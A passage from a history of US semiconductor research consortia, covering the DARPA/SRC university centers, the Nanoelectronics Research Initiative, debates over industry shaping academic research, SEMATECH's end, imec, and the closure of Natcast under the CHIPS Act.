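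SEMATECH and SRC stopped supporting the roadmap after the 2013 edition. The Semiconductor Industry Association sponsored the 2015 edition, which came out in July 2016, and then stopped too. By then the IEEE, an engineers' professional society, had announced the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems as a successor, led by Gargini. It covers more kinds of technology, but the chip makers' trade associations do not jointly sponsor it as they did the old roadmap, so suppliers probably have less reason to treat its dates as a sign of what customers will buy.

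## 1997 to 2026: University centers funded jointly by DARPA and the chip industry

The roadmap listed problems that nobody knew how to solve, but a supplier with a machine to deliver in three years had little reason to work on a problem 10 or 15 years away. SRC's ordinary contracts were also poorly suited to such problems, because each funded one small group for about three years. In 1997 SRC set up a non-profit subsidiary, the Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation (MARCO), to fund much larger centers that several universities would share. DARPA paid part of the cost.

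SEMATECH had already paid for university research centers, called Centers of Excellence, which SRC administered. After the consortium's first four years, 11 universities had them, according to National Academies Press. But SEMATECH's plan ended in 1993, which left little room for research that might take a decade.

SSTI, a US non-profit that promotes technology-based economic development, set out the case for longer-term centers in *Microelectronics Research Centers Selected*. The Defense Department and the big corporate laboratories had cut their spending on chip research. The National Research Council adds that many of the laboratories behind advances such as the transistor had closed or changed their strategy. University research might have filled the gap, but it had become short-term, partly because industry was paying for it. That finding was awkward for SRC, whose main job was paying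 for university research on industry's behalf.

Professors also weren't collaborating enough. An engineer testing a new metal for a chip's wires needs a circuit designer to say how long the wires will be and a process engineer to say whether the metal will survive later manufacturing steps. Separate contracts at three universities don't bring those people together.

### The Focus Center Research Program

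DARPA (2021) dates the first programme, the Focus Center Research Program (FCRP), to 1998. Berkeley led ten universities working on design software and testing, and Georgia Tech led six working on wiring. The themes came from the American roadmap.

According to SSTI, the Semiconductor Industry Association paid half of the centers' funding, DARPA a quarter and SEMATECH a quarter. SSTI describes SEMATECH as a group of suppliers, so the article probably means SEMI/SEMATECH, the suppliers' association. Either way, industry paid about three quarters. The sponsors hoped to fund six centers at about $10 million a year each, and to spend up to $600 million over ten years.

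The sponsors soon had to plan for less. In DARPA's *Semiconductor Technology Focus Center Research Program* (2000), they invited proposals for three more centers and expected to have about $100 million over three years for those and the two existing centers. That came to about $6.7 million a year for each center, a third less than SSTI's figure. MARCO expected to pay more than half. The American chip industry spent $14 billion on research and development in 2000, so the centers' planned annual budget was about a quarter of one percent of that.

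The centers were supposed to produce "radical innovation", but the first criterion for choosing them included their likely impact on the longest-term problems on the industry's roadmap. They were still working on problems the industry had already identified.

### STARnet

In DARPA's *Focused Center Research Program (FCRP) Research Announcement* (2012), the sponsors of the next phase asked for research beyond the horizon of the international roadmap and for "off-Roadmap opportunities". One group of topics covered complex systems such as networks of sensors, and the other covered technologies to follow CMOS, which SRC's separate Nanoelectronics Research Initiative was already looking for. DARPA thought the improvements expected at the time were likely to be evolutionary.

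The new centers opened in January 2013 as STARnet (Semiconductor Technology Advanced Research Network). SRC announced six of them, with $194 million in funding over five years. Awards now lasted up to five years instead of three, to give students time to finish their degrees. Each center's share was about $6 million a year, according to Gilroy's *Notre Dame to be part of $194-million university research center network*.

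DARPA's share of the funding had grown. ExecutiveBiz's *MARCO to Continue Support for DARPA's Multi-University Research Network Devt Program* reports a $15.5 million DARPA contract for STARnet's fifth year. The whole programme cost an average of $38.8 million a year, so DARPA was paying about 40 percent if that contract was typical.

### JUMP and JUMP 2.0

The Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP) followed in January 2018. DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018) puts its funding at up to $200 million over five years, again for six centers. A slide in Lewis's *ERI Kickoff and Page 3 Team Announcement* (2018) shows a 60/40 funding split but does not make clear whether DARPA or industry paid the larger share. The STARnet contract suggests that industry did.

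Four of JUMP's six centers focused on applications rather than technologies: brain-inspired computing for autonomous machines, very high-frequency communications and sensing, networks that link sensors to the cloud, and processing data inside memory. DARPA's *JUMP* explains that companies increasingly had to distinguish their products by something other than smaller transistors. The other two centers worked on computer architecture and on new materials and devices.

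JUMP 2.0 opened in January 2023 with seven centers. Its funding was $230 million, according to NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology facilities. By then the sponsors could no longer use the old roadmap, so they took their research challenges from the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors, which SRC had published in 2021. The challenges included the growing energy demand of computing and the security of connected AI systems. SRC expected the results to come into use in 8 to 12 years.

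| Programme | Years | Centers | Money | DARPA's or the Pentagon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRP | 1998–2012 | 2 at first | about $100 million expected for three years after the 2000 call | 25%, later under half |
| STARnet | 2013–2017 | 6 | $194 million over five years | about 40% |
| JUMP | 2018–2022 | 6 | up to $200 million over five years | probably 40% |
| JUMP 2.0 | 2023–2027 | 7 | $230 million over five years | unclear |

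The yearly budget rose from about $33 million after the 2000 call to $46 million under JUMP 2.0, which has more centers. But U.S. prices rose by roughly 70 percent between 2001 and 2023, so the later budget buys about a fifth less research.

The shares fit fairly well with SRC's rule of thumb that industry pays a smaller share when research is further from use. JUMP 2.0 funds research somewhat further from use than JUMP did, so its companies might be expected to pay less of the cost.

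### Who decides what a center does

The sponsors listed seven themes in SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021) and invited teams of universities to propose a center for each. DARPA said that it and the companies would choose the final themes after seeing the proposals. The list of centers in DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* shows that they kept all seven, so in practice the sponsors set the themes and the professors decided how to study them.

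Teams sent in six-page white papers by March 2022. The companies and DARPA picked the most promising papers, told those teams how to improve, and asked for full proposals by June. The programme's Governing Council then chose the winners. MARCO runs the programme under the council's direction. The programme also has a Science Advisory Board.

A competition among large teams favours professors who already know one another. SRC therefore required that at least a quarter of each center's faculty be new to SRC and at least a quarter be early in their careers. A professor without a team could submit an idea for a single project. The idea could not be funded on its own, but SRC passed the contact details of promising applicants to the teams it had invited.

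Each center must hold annual reviews and meet the companies' liaisons, as SRC's ordinary projects do. Centers working on whole systems must also set a numerical "grand challenge" to meet before the programme ends. Sponsors' main chance to change direction comes after two and a half years, when they can redirect work within a center but don't reopen the competition. Members can change the direction of SRC's ordinary programmes every year, so a center's professors have more freedom to follow an idea that looks unpromising at first. Sponsors can also add work, as when SRC (2020) invited proposals for extra JUMP projects to start in January 2021.

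SRC's launch announcement, *SRC Launches JUMP 2.0 Consortium Aimed at Leap-Ahead Microelectronics Revolution*, listed research results, fundamental intellectual property and trained students as benefits for members. SRC didn't spell out the licences in its call for proposals, but it asked applicants to declare any existing patent that might block use of the results. The terms are probably close to the royalty-free licences in SRC's ordinary contracts. The federal government normally keeps its own free licence to inventions that universities make with its grants.

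### What DARPA wants and what the companies want

DARPA described its needs for JUMP as computing for autonomous and distributed systems, including electronic warfare, secure communications and advanced imaging. It wanted systems that it could transfer to the military and industry within five years and that would be ready for field use within ten. The companies wanted better products and people to hire.

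Military and commercial interests overlap most on energy, since a drone and a data center both benefit from a chip that does the same work with less power. They overlap less on a radio circuit for radar, which the Pentagon might want in thousands while a chip maker needs a market of millions. DARPA emphasizes mobile networks for self-driving cars and intelligent highways in its description of the high-frequency center, so a project can have a commercial purpose and still interest the military. It's less clear what happens when sponsors have to choose between two projects and only one has a commercial use, since the companies pay more but DARPA's money is harder to replace.

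Defence contractors help to bridge the gap because they know what the military buys and are used to making things in small numbers. Raytheon and United Technologies sponsored STARnet, and Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin sponsored JUMP.

The sponsors' nationality is another possible source of friction. Only American universities can receive the money, yet JUMP's sponsors included Samsung and TSMC. If they got the usual SRC licences, DARPA was helping to pay for research that foreign chip makers could use. SEMATECH had refused to admit NEC in 1988 on weaker grounds. But by 2018 only a handful of companies made the most advanced chips, and two of them were in Asia. If those two couldn't use the research, it would have had fewer routes into a product.

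### A center for distributed computing

The University of Illinois leads ACE, a JUMP 2.0 center whose theme is "Systems and Architectures for Distributed Compute". According to the University of Illinois' *UIUC faculty to lead or help lead four new JUMP 2.0 multi-university centers*, the computer scientist Josep Torrellas directs the center and SRC is providing $31.5 million, with matching funds from the universities.

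ACE's main goal is a large cut in the energy that distributed computing uses. Computers often fetch data from far away to run a short program on it, and moving the data can take more energy than the calculation. Torrellas's team wants to break programs into very small tasks and send those to wherever the data is, across a hierarchy running from small computers near the user to the largest data centres. Each site would have many kinds of specialised chip. The hardware, network and software would all have to change together, which is a good reason to fund a center instead of 20 professors working separately.

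SRC gives ACE $6.3 million a year. SRC recommended that a center have up to four sub-themes with about five projects each. If ACE has 20 projects, each gets about $315,000 a year before matching funds, three times the limit on an ordinary SRC packaging contract. JUMP supported more than 500 graduate students on about $40 million a year. If that was the number at any one time, JUMP spent about $80,000 per student each year. At that rate, SRC's money would support about 80 students at ACE.

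By late 2026 ACE has been running for nearly four years, long enough to produce papers and its first doctoral graduates. SRC expected JUMP 2.0's research to lead to commercial and military opportunities between 2030 and 2035. The lack of a product from ACE so far is therefore little evidence of whether the center is succeeding, and a long list of papers would not be much evidence either.

### Papers, graduates and use

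The older centers should be easier to judge, and a few cases look like successful handovers. Illinois led a STARnet center, and in July 2018, months after STARnet ended, DARPA announced $8.3 million for an Illinois team under Naresh Shanbhag to develop computing inside memory. The team's partners were Princeton and two former STARnet sponsors, GlobalFoundries and Raytheon. Minnesota, which also led a STARnet center, received $0.8 million for magnetic memory.

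The programmes' designers wanted roughly this route, in which companies that had followed the university research joined the next stage while DARPA paid for it. But Lewis doesn't say that either project grew out of a center, and both universities would have been strong candidates anyway. The awards are also contracts for more research, so neither shows that the work led to a chip in a phone or a missile.

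The 500 students are an output, like papers or patents. A company probably benefits from hiring one of them, but the number doesn't show how many of them companies hired or whether anyone used their research. FCRP's first projects are more than 25 years old, so any products based on them should exist by now. SRC's 2011 account of commercial uses of its research doesn't indicate whether any of that research came from the centers.

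Sponsors' decisions to stay or leave are some evidence of how much they valued the centers. Four of STARnet's eight company sponsors (IBM, Intel, Micron and Raytheon) went on to sponsor JUMP, a respectable but not overwhelming share. Applied Materials, GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments and United Technologies did not. Some of them may have left because JUMP's themes, which had shifted from devices towards applications, suited them less. Seven new companies joined JUMP, and JUMP 2.0 has more than a dozen sponsors.

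### Where JUMP 2.0 stands

JUMP 2.0's five-year awards began on 1 January 2023, so the program is due to end in December 2027. Its checkpoint was in mid-2025. In 2024, SRCco, which does business as MARCO, made grants totaling close to the $46 million a year that JUMP 2.0's budget implies.

DARPA seems to have moved JUMP 2.0 to a new budget line rather than ended its funding. According to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a commercial summary of the defence budget, the old line had $293 million in 2025, and the Pentagon requested nothing for it in fiscal 2026. But HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a new line, with a request of $360.5 million, whose main microelectronics project is a consortium of universities and industry. Like JUMP 2.0, the consortium covers analog hardware, memory, data storage and energy efficiency.

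SRC and DARPA do not appear to have announced a successor to JUMP 2.0 by early December 2026, but they are not yet late. They invited proposals about nine months before STARnet opened and about a year before JUMP 2.0 did. If they want new centers in January 2028, they would normally publish a call by April 2027.

SRC's newest programme, SPARC, has gone back to three-year contracts for individual projects, so it does not replace the centers. LaPedus still lists DARPA among SRC's partners in 2026. But SPARC gives the companies a cheaper way to buy university research on packaging and devices, and some may prefer it to another five years of centers.

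## Did industry-set research needs narrow academic work?

SRC's members vote on which topics to fund, and the companies that sponsor its larger centers help set the centers' themes. Most of these companies make, design or buy chips built from CMOS transistors. Professors who want this funding have a reason to propose improvements to CMOS and drop ideas for replacing it. If enough of them do this for long enough, the field could reach the limits of CMOS with few alternatives and few people trained to work on them.

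This worry combines several complaints. Companies might fund fewer topics, or only work they can use soon. They might delay publication or keep results secret. Professors might lose the freedom to choose their own research direction, even if companies want a wide range of ideas.

### SRC's share of silicon research

In 1991 SRC supported more than half of the "silicon-related generic research" at US universities, according to the National Science Foundation (1991), and had committed more than $150 million since 1982. SRC probably supplied the figure for its share, which comes from the summary of a grant it received, and the figure depends on what counts as generic. But even if the true share was a third, SRC would have been hard for a professor of silicon technology to ignore.

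Spencer, SEMATECH's second chief executive, and Seidel wrote in *International Technology Roadmaps* (about 1995) that the US government also used the industry's roadmap to help decide its own priorities for chip research. The roadmap assumed mainstream silicon CMOS and left out non-silicon technologies. SRC rearranged its research programme to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, according to Khan. A professor's non-silicon idea could therefore fall outside the priorities of both SRC and a federal agency because the roadmap had left it out.

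The 1994 edition of the roadmap acknowledged this danger. Its section "Needs Not Addressed" encouraged research on new kinds of device and warned that the industry was doing too little to understand how far transistors could shrink. The 1997 edition mentioned the subject only briefly.

Khan concludes that the roadmap pulled academic research towards the industry's most pressing short-term problems, relying on Robert Burger, SRC's chief scientist for many years, and a later paper by Spencer and Seidel. Burger, Spencer and Seidel had all helped to run the industry's joint programmes and had some reason to defend them, so their accounts are fairly good evidence that research horizons became shorter.

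There is much less evidence of secrecy, since SRC's rules delay publication but do not prevent it.

### A neglected subject and some expensive alternatives

SRC's share was large partly because the field had been small. Khan reports that in 1982 American universities did little research on chip manufacturing, although the companies saw it as a critical weakness. SRC included "sciences" in the name of its Manufacturing Sciences programme to make the subject more appealing to academics. It also made the Coordinated Science Laboratory (CSL) at the University of Illinois a lead institution for designing reliable chips. Support from SRC and NASA led to CSL's first research centre, according to the laboratory's *Sizing Up the Competition* (2017). In these cases, a list of industry needs widened what universities studied.

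Hodges, in *Industry-University Cooperation, and the Emergence of Start-Up Companies*, argues that cooperative research with companies makes academic work better and more significant. Hodges taught at Berkeley, one of the four universities that received the most from SRC in its early years, so this view may reflect a place where such cooperation worked unusually well.

Some of the growth in university chip research would probably have happened without SRC, because other bodies were also drawing departments into the field. In 1982, the year SRC began, Physics Today described a new microelectronics center in North Carolina that would support graduate students at five universities and pay for chip-making laboratories where physics and chemistry departments could teach.

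Research on alternatives can also waste money and effort if nobody uses it. In 1967 IBM began a project to build computers from superconducting switches, hoping for faster circuits that used much less power. It cancelled the project in 1983 because technical problems remained and silicon had nearly caught up. Engineers had been predicting the end of silicon's progress since the 1960s, but for decades other engineers found ways around each limit. A professor who ignored these warnings in 1980 and worked on better silicon chips would have made a good choice.

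### Professors who did not believe the offer

By the mid-1990s, professors who worked with SRC were increasingly frustrated by their lack of academic freedom, according to Khan, who drew on about 50 interviews, 70 hours of watching SRC's meetings and conference calls, and SRC's archives. Their frustration was one reason for the Focus Center Research Program, which gave the heads of its centers more room to choose their research. Even so, most of the centers' work stayed within silicon CMOS for much of the following decade, because the professors had built their careers and expertise on it.

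Cornell's experience shows how hard it was to change direction. In the spring of 1999 SRC asked a nanoscience center there, which had been working on very small CMOS transistors, to look for a replacement for CMOS instead. In September the center proposed combining CMOS with devices that control single electrons. SRC's reviewers criticised the proposal in October for not reaching far enough, and SRC did not fund it. The center's report describes "uncertainty and turmoil among faculty and students".

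Jeff Welser of IBM met the same problem a few years later as founding director of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), which the companies started to find a successor to CMOS. He told Khan that the companies asked professors for something other than a field-effect transistor (FET), the type used in CMOS, but "everything they showed us was an FET", in a range of new materials. For years SRC's reviewers had dismissed strange ideas as unworkable, and the professors did not believe that the companies now wanted such ideas.

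This account is the best evidence from the chip industry that academic research narrowed, because it comes from a member company's own manager and describes a lasting effect. The companies had changed what they were willing to fund, but professors kept proposing what had won money before.

Khan's interviews probably understate the complaints. Some academics resented the loss of freedom early in the NRI, but those who had taken its money were "coy" about what the companies demanded of them. All 17 university researchers and center heads on Khan's list had worked with NRI or STARnet money. Professors who had failed to get funding, or had left the field, might have been more critical.

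### The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative

While SRC concentrated on CMOS in the 1990s, DARPA funded research on alternatives through its ULTRA Electronics programme. The grants went mainly to defence contractors and universities, and some supported work that Texas Instruments had begun in its own laboratory in the 1980s. When the company closed that laboratory, several of the researchers moved to universities. Alan Seabaugh, who had worked in the Texas Instruments group, later ran one of the NRI's centers. The companies therefore had some experts to turn to, largely because DARPA had funded work outside their list.

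For the 2001 roadmap, engineers compared the leading alternatives with CMOS and found none that was better on cost, speed, energy and density together. In 2003, four people closely involved with SRC's research analysed the basic physics of switching. They found that no switch that works by moving electrons could get much beyond the best CMOS, because of the need to remove the heat it gives off. They therefore wanted research on switches that represent information in some other way, for example through the electron's spin, a magnetic property.

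In January 2004 Paolo Gargini of Intel proposed a research institute that would cost about $600 million a year, mostly in public money. In June the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association chose a smaller programme instead. Its goal was to discover new non-CMOS devices and transfer them to industry by 2020. It began in 2005 and funded its first university centers in 2006.

Member companies paid about $1 million a year each, and NIST added $2.75 million a year from 2007. If all five chip makers with researchers on the technical committee paid, these contributions totaled a little under $8 million a year, or just over 1 percent of the cost of Gargini's institute. State governments, universities and equipment donations added more. The National Science Foundation also paid 90 percent of the cost of some joint projects at its own centers.

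NIST said it chose the NRI in an open competition, while Khan describes the call as tailor-made for the NRI. Both can be true, since few other groups could have qualified for a call for consortia working on what comes after CMOS.

The companies encouraged professors in their home states to organize centers. Intel worked with a group led by UCLA, Texas Instruments with universities in Texas, and IBM with universities in New York. A fourth center, at Notre Dame, won an open competition in 2008. The heads of the UCLA and Texas centers had each held more than 25 SRC contracts, so the companies relied on people they knew. But many of the other researchers had never worked with SRC. The Texas center held workshops to teach scientists from other fields how a CMOS device works and why the industry needed a new one.

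Companies also lent employees to the centers. One from Intel spent five years at UCLA, mostly getting the spin researchers to work together. One from Texas Instruments shared six patents with researchers at the Texas center, nearly half of the programme's total when Khan counted. Both said they held back from patenting more to stay on good terms with the academics.

### Testing the candidates

At first each center measured its own devices, and the companies found the results unreliable, so from 2009 the NRI used common benchmarks. Researchers had to explain how their device would perform a standard task, such as adding two numbers, and estimate the area, time and energy it would need. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (Nikonov and Young, 2013) describes a version of the method developed at Intel.

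*Uniform Methodology of Benchmarking Beyond-CMOS Devices*, a short account of the same work, identified the tunnelling transistor and devices that use waves of electron spin as promising. It estimated more than 10^15 integer operations per second on each square centimetre, with less than one watt of power, which works out to less than 10^-15 joules per operation. Few of the devices had working prototypes, so these are estimates of what someone might build one day. The tunnelling transistor switches differently from a conventional FET but is still an FET, the type of device that the companies had asked professors to move beyond.

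Some academics feared that the companies would use the benchmarks to kill projects. They later told Khan that the benchmarking had helped them understand the industry's problems, and they changed their designs in response. In 2011 the NRI's managers asked each center to concentrate on fewer ideas. The Albany center went from 21 lead researchers working on four kinds of device to 14 working on two. This narrowed the research, but a small program couldn't pay for every idea indefinitely, and the companies at least had a consistent way of choosing.

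From 2013 the NRI had three centers. NIST renewed its support and widened the work from single switches to circuits, including devices that combine logic with memory. SRC announced a successor program, nCORE, in 2016. By March 2017 the NRI had supported 330 faculty members and 700 students at 63 institutions, according to *Highlights from the Nanoelectronics for 2020 and Beyond (Nanoelectronics) NSI* (2017), a report from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US government research on nanotechnology. Industry money may have affected their work in other ways, but it didn't stop them from publishing. They had published 3,362 papers and applied for 62 patents, about 54 papers for each application.

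The 2020 target for finding a successor to CMOS passed without one. The physics is a simpler explanation for this than the years when SRC funded little besides CMOS research. The alternatives that DARPA had supported through the 1990s did not beat CMOS either. More university research in that decade might have trained more people, but nobody has shown that it would have produced a successor.

### A question that suited the companies

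The NRI's membership may also have been too narrow. Its members were large chip manufacturers, and they asked for a better switch. Khan points out that equipment suppliers, large chip buyers and chip designers without factories were missing, which made it harder to rethink the whole computer. By 2017, specialised chips for tasks such as machine learning, still made in CMOS, were bringing gains that Khan puts at orders of magnitude beyond what better transistors could offer. A consortium that included the companies designing these chips might have given professors a different problem to work on.

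The companies' preferences also influenced public research funding. Under an agreement that began in 2004, researchers chosen by SRC reviewed proposals to a National Science Foundation programme on silicon nanoelectronics. In 2010 federal agencies began a joint nanoelectronics initiative whose first theme matched the NRI's. Industry reviewers can spot a device that no factory could build, but they may also lead public funders to overlook the same ideas the industry does.

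Industry did not control everything, though. DARPA moved much of its own money to quantum computing, which the NRI did not study.

Meanwhile, SRC was giving single members more say through "customization" programmes, in which a company can direct its money to particular projects. Khan observes that part of the consortium has in effect become a private contract organisation. A professor in such a programme answers to one company, which threatens independence more than answering to a committee of twenty.

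### Choosing professors or changing them

If SRC's professors mostly study CMOS, they may have changed their topics to get funding, or SRC may have picked people who already studied it. A survey can show the same pattern either way. Selection can also distort comparisons of output. Suppose the average professor publishes four papers a year and companies choose professors who already publish six. A survey will find that industry-funded professors publish 50 percent more than average, even if the funding has changed nothing.

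The best-known surveys of industry-funded academics, by David Blumenthal and colleagues, covered biotechnology and the life sciences. *For Knowledge and Profit* (Cohen, Florida and Randazzese, 1996) summarises the results. In 1984 researchers with industry money were more productive than their peers, both academically and commercially. In 1994 this was still true of those with modest industry funding, but those who relied on companies for a large share of their support were significantly less productive. Heavy dependence might have harmed their work, or weaker researchers might have turned to companies after failing to get public grants. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the positive link between industry money and academic output is somewhat particular to the life sciences, so it is a poor guide to semiconductor research.

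Industry's share of university research funding rose from 2.6 percent in 1970 to 7.3 percent in 1993. The share was small overall, but in some fields, such as silicon, one industry body paid for much of the work. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued for keeping academic and industrial research largely separate, because companies would draw scientists away from fundamental problems and towards immediate ones. Nathan Rosenberg and Richard Nelson replied that work on practical problems often leads to fundamental discoveries.

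Rosenberg and Nelson also conducted most of the interviews for the Government-University-Industry Research Roundtable's *Industrial Perspectives on Innovation and Interactions with Universities* (1991), which covers 17 senior research managers. Most wanted universities to stay with long-term basic research and leave products to companies. Peter Boer of the chemicals company W.R. Grace accepted that its contracts might shift the direction of university research, but called this voluntary because it began with a professor's proposal. Boer's argument is weaker in a field where most of the money comes from one source. The managers may also have been describing what they wanted from universities in general, rather than what they would fund themselves.

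A better test would follow the same professors before and after their first SRC contract, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed one. This is probably feasible, because SRC keeps a database of its contracts and its first call drew proposals from dozens of universities that did not win. If the winners' topics moved towards the needs list and the losers' didn't, that would be good evidence that the contracts influenced what professors studied.

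Selection can narrow the field as a whole as much as influence can, though. If only CMOS specialists win contracts, they hire the students, some of whom become the next professors. The field can then narrow even if no professor changes topic.

Rival AI developers could likewise narrow academic work if they jointly chose which university safety research to fund. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all build large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and their engineers might see little use in safety methods for other kinds of systems. The companies can also influence academics without paying them, by deciding who may examine their models and how closely. In chip research, DARPA kept other ideas alive because it judged them by its own standards. A public funder of AI safety research could do the same if it didn't let the developers' engineers choose its projects.

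## 2003 to 2026: The end of SEMATECH and the attempts to replace it

SEMATECH had relied on its members' dues since federal payments ended in 1996. New York State then offered it public money to move its work from Austin to Albany. The state's incentives in 2003 and 2008 totaled $460 million, according to Area Development's *Sematech Moves Two Chip Programs to Albany, New York* (2010).

New York was trying to build a local chip industry. The National Research Council's *New York's Nanotechnology Model* (2013) traces the region's revival to the early 1990s and to people at a technical university, General Electric and IBM's research center. SEMATECH's move from Austin to Albany took years. In June 2010 it was still transferring its research on the early steps of building transistors. That October, with its headquarters already in Albany, it announced that its manufacturing arm would follow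 in a $100 million project. According to UAlbany's *International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative to Relocate Its Headquarters and Operations* (2010), the project would create more than 100 jobs and prepare for 450mm wafers. The state put in $20 million, and the manufacturing arm and its industry partners were to invest the other $80 million (Nanowerk, 2010).

### How the largest members left

In March 2015 Intel confirmed that it had left SEMATECH. Samsung and TSMC followed, and in May SEMATECH stopped being independent and became part of the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?*. The entry *SEMATECH* in a directory of consortia gives the same year and lists the organisation as inactive. SEMATECH and the university declined to comment at the time, so most of what is known about the reasons comes from analysts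 and unnamed former members.

According to the SemiWiki opinion piece *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?*, Intel had been SEMATECH's largest financial supporter. If three members of a ten-member consortium each paid 20 percent of the budget and then left, the other seven would have to pay two and a half times as much to keep the same programme, and most of them would probably leave too.

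The dues were probably not the main problem. The ten chip makers with the largest research budgets spent a total of $31.8 billion on research in 2014. SEMATECH's whole budget in the early 1990s, about $200 million a year, would have been well under 1 percent of that. Risto Puhakka of VLSI Research thought Intel, Samsung and TSMC had asked what they were getting in return. There were also fewer companies left to share with, because developing a new manufacturing process now cost about $1.3 billion and only a handful of chip makers could afford it.

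One former member blamed New York, telling Semiconductor Engineering that the companies' authority was "marginalized" when SEMATECH went from being funded by its members to depending partly on state money, and that collaboration then stalled. This is a single anonymous account, but it fits the earlier history, in which the companies kept control of the programme while the federal government was paying.

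The equipment suppliers had also changed since SEMATECH began helping them, when most were small companies. By 2015 an executive at Lam Research put the typical cost of developing a new set of equipment at $100 million, and the large suppliers were paying such sums themselves. The chip makers' investment in ASML, which supported printing with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, had also bypassed SEMATECH. In 2018 Applied Materials announced a $600 million investment in a research center on the Albany campus where SEMATECH had ended up, with a $250 million state grant, according to SUNY's *Empire State Development and The State University of New York Announce New* (2018). Device makers and suppliers had learned to work together through SEMATECH and no longer needed its help to do so.

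The members' decisions in 2015 ended SEMATECH, though the loss of federal money may have weakened it. CSIS puts more weight on that loss, which it says shrank the consortium and left too little investment to keep it vibrant. But SEMATECH lasted 19 years without federal money, about twice as long as it had lasted with it.

### Why imec lasted longer

Intel, Samsung and TSMC still took part in shared research. All three stayed in the separate consortium for 450mm wafers, although that project was already on hold. They also belonged to imec, a non-profit research center in Belgium, as did GlobalFoundries and Micron.

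Companies pay imec only for the research programmes they choose to join. imec's permanent scientists do most of the work in its own facilities, alongside engineers from partner companies. All partners in a programme can use its joint results, but a company that pays for separate work can keep those results to itself. SEMATECH, by contrast, charged each member a share of its chip sales to fund the whole agenda and relied on staff whom members lent for about two years.

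The programme fees let a company drop one subject without leaving imec, and the permanent staff keep their knowledge when a partner goes. But these two features alone don't explain imec's survival, because MCC, the other Austin consortium, had both and still struggled to get its research used.

imec has also had a patient government. It began in 1984 entirely on public money, and by 2024 industry paid 75 percent of its budget, according to Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. The budget is about a billion dollars a year, so the remaining quarter is roughly $250 million, more than SEMATECH's public and private money together in its best-funded years, before allowing for inflation. This lets imec maintain a laboratory that companies want to use even when several of them cut their spending at once. New York was subsidising SEMATECH too when its biggest members left,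 so public money helps only if the companies still find the research useful.

### A new center under the CHIPS Act

In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the Commerce Department $11 billion for chip research. The law required the department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of companies and public bodies that would do advanced research, build prototypes and train workers.

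Many people saw SEMATECH as the model. CSIS concluded from SEMATECH's history that industry should lead the new center, the government should pay through flexible grants, and companies should lend their best engineers. It also recommended welcoming companies from allied countries, since SEMATECH had failed to build a supply chain from American firms alone. CSIS warned that SEMATECH had started with a narrow target, a particular generation of CMOS chips, whereas the new center was supposed to cover almost everything. It considered the plan for the center to support itself after five years a potentially fatal weakness, and noted that imec still received public money after 40 years.

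The Commerce Department decided that an independent non-profit should run the center. In April 2023 it invited nominations for a committee, which chose the non-profit's board that October. According to NIST, the board announced in November that it had incorporated the organisation, called Natcast. A former government adviser told Zhang that Natcast's independence was meant partly to protect long-term research from the yearly fight over federal budgets.

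By January 2025 the department had signed agreements with Natcast worth $7.4 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). (NIST's *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* gives a figure of up to $6.3 billion for running the center, so the larger total probably includes a separate packaging facility.) Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned three research sites:

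- a center for EUV printing in Albany, for which it awarded $825 million
- a facility in Arizona for prototypes and packaging
- a design center in California

These would have let companies and universities test ideas that were too large for a university laboratory but too uncertain for a production line.

### How the government closed Natcast

The second Trump administration took office four days after the department signed the main agreement. People who had overseen Natcast told Zhang that approvals for its research plans, awards and facilities then stopped. Natcast still opened the Albany center on 14 July 2025, according to its *2025 NSTC Symposium* (2025).

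On 25 August Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast's chief executive that the agreements had no legal force. A federal agency may create a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically allows it, and Lutnick (2025) argued that the CHIPS Act did not. He pointed out that department officials had chosen the selection committee and written a 250-page guide to setting up the non-profit, with draft bylaws that Natcast had copied almost word for word. He also objected that the agreement ran for ten years, required yearly payments, and did not let the government end it at will, as government contracts normally do. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, he called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists.

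Lutnick's legal argument is stronger than his complaint that Natcast was unaccountable. The Justice Department supported the legal argument in a published opinion, though it admitted there that it had informally told the previous administration the plan was lawful. The complaint is harder to reconcile with a former board member's account, in which the Commerce Department could veto every Natcast programme. That control makes Natcast look more like an arm of the government, which helps Lutnick's legal case, but it also means Commerce could already stop projects it disliked.

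SEMATECH was less exposed to this kind of attack. Its member companies had incorporated it themselves, four months before Congress authorised any grants, and they paid half the cost. Natcast got almost all its money from one department. When the department withdrew, Natcast had members but no large private income. It laid off its staff and ceased operations in September 2025.

GAO found that the department recovered most of the money it had paid out but lost $64.1 million on costs such as leases. GAO also estimated that the change wasted at least two years of planning.

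### What remains of the center

The Commerce Department now runs the center itself. Under NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), members include companies that receive the department's research awards, federal agencies, and others it invites. The department must ask members about their priorities, but the charter gives them no vote, whereas each SEMATECH member had a seat on the board. The charter also commits no funds.

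In May 2026 officials told GAO that they had not yet discussed the center with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO concluded in August that the department had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and the department agreed to write one.

Meanwhile, the department has been awarding research money directly to companies in exchange for shares. xLight received $150 million to develop a new light source for EUV printing, SandboxAQ received $500 million to search for chip materials with AI, and I-Pulse received $250 million for chips that work in harsh environments. The department added more awards on the same terms in July, according to NIST. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports that in October the department announced up to $389 million for four firms,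 mainly for power chips and their materials.

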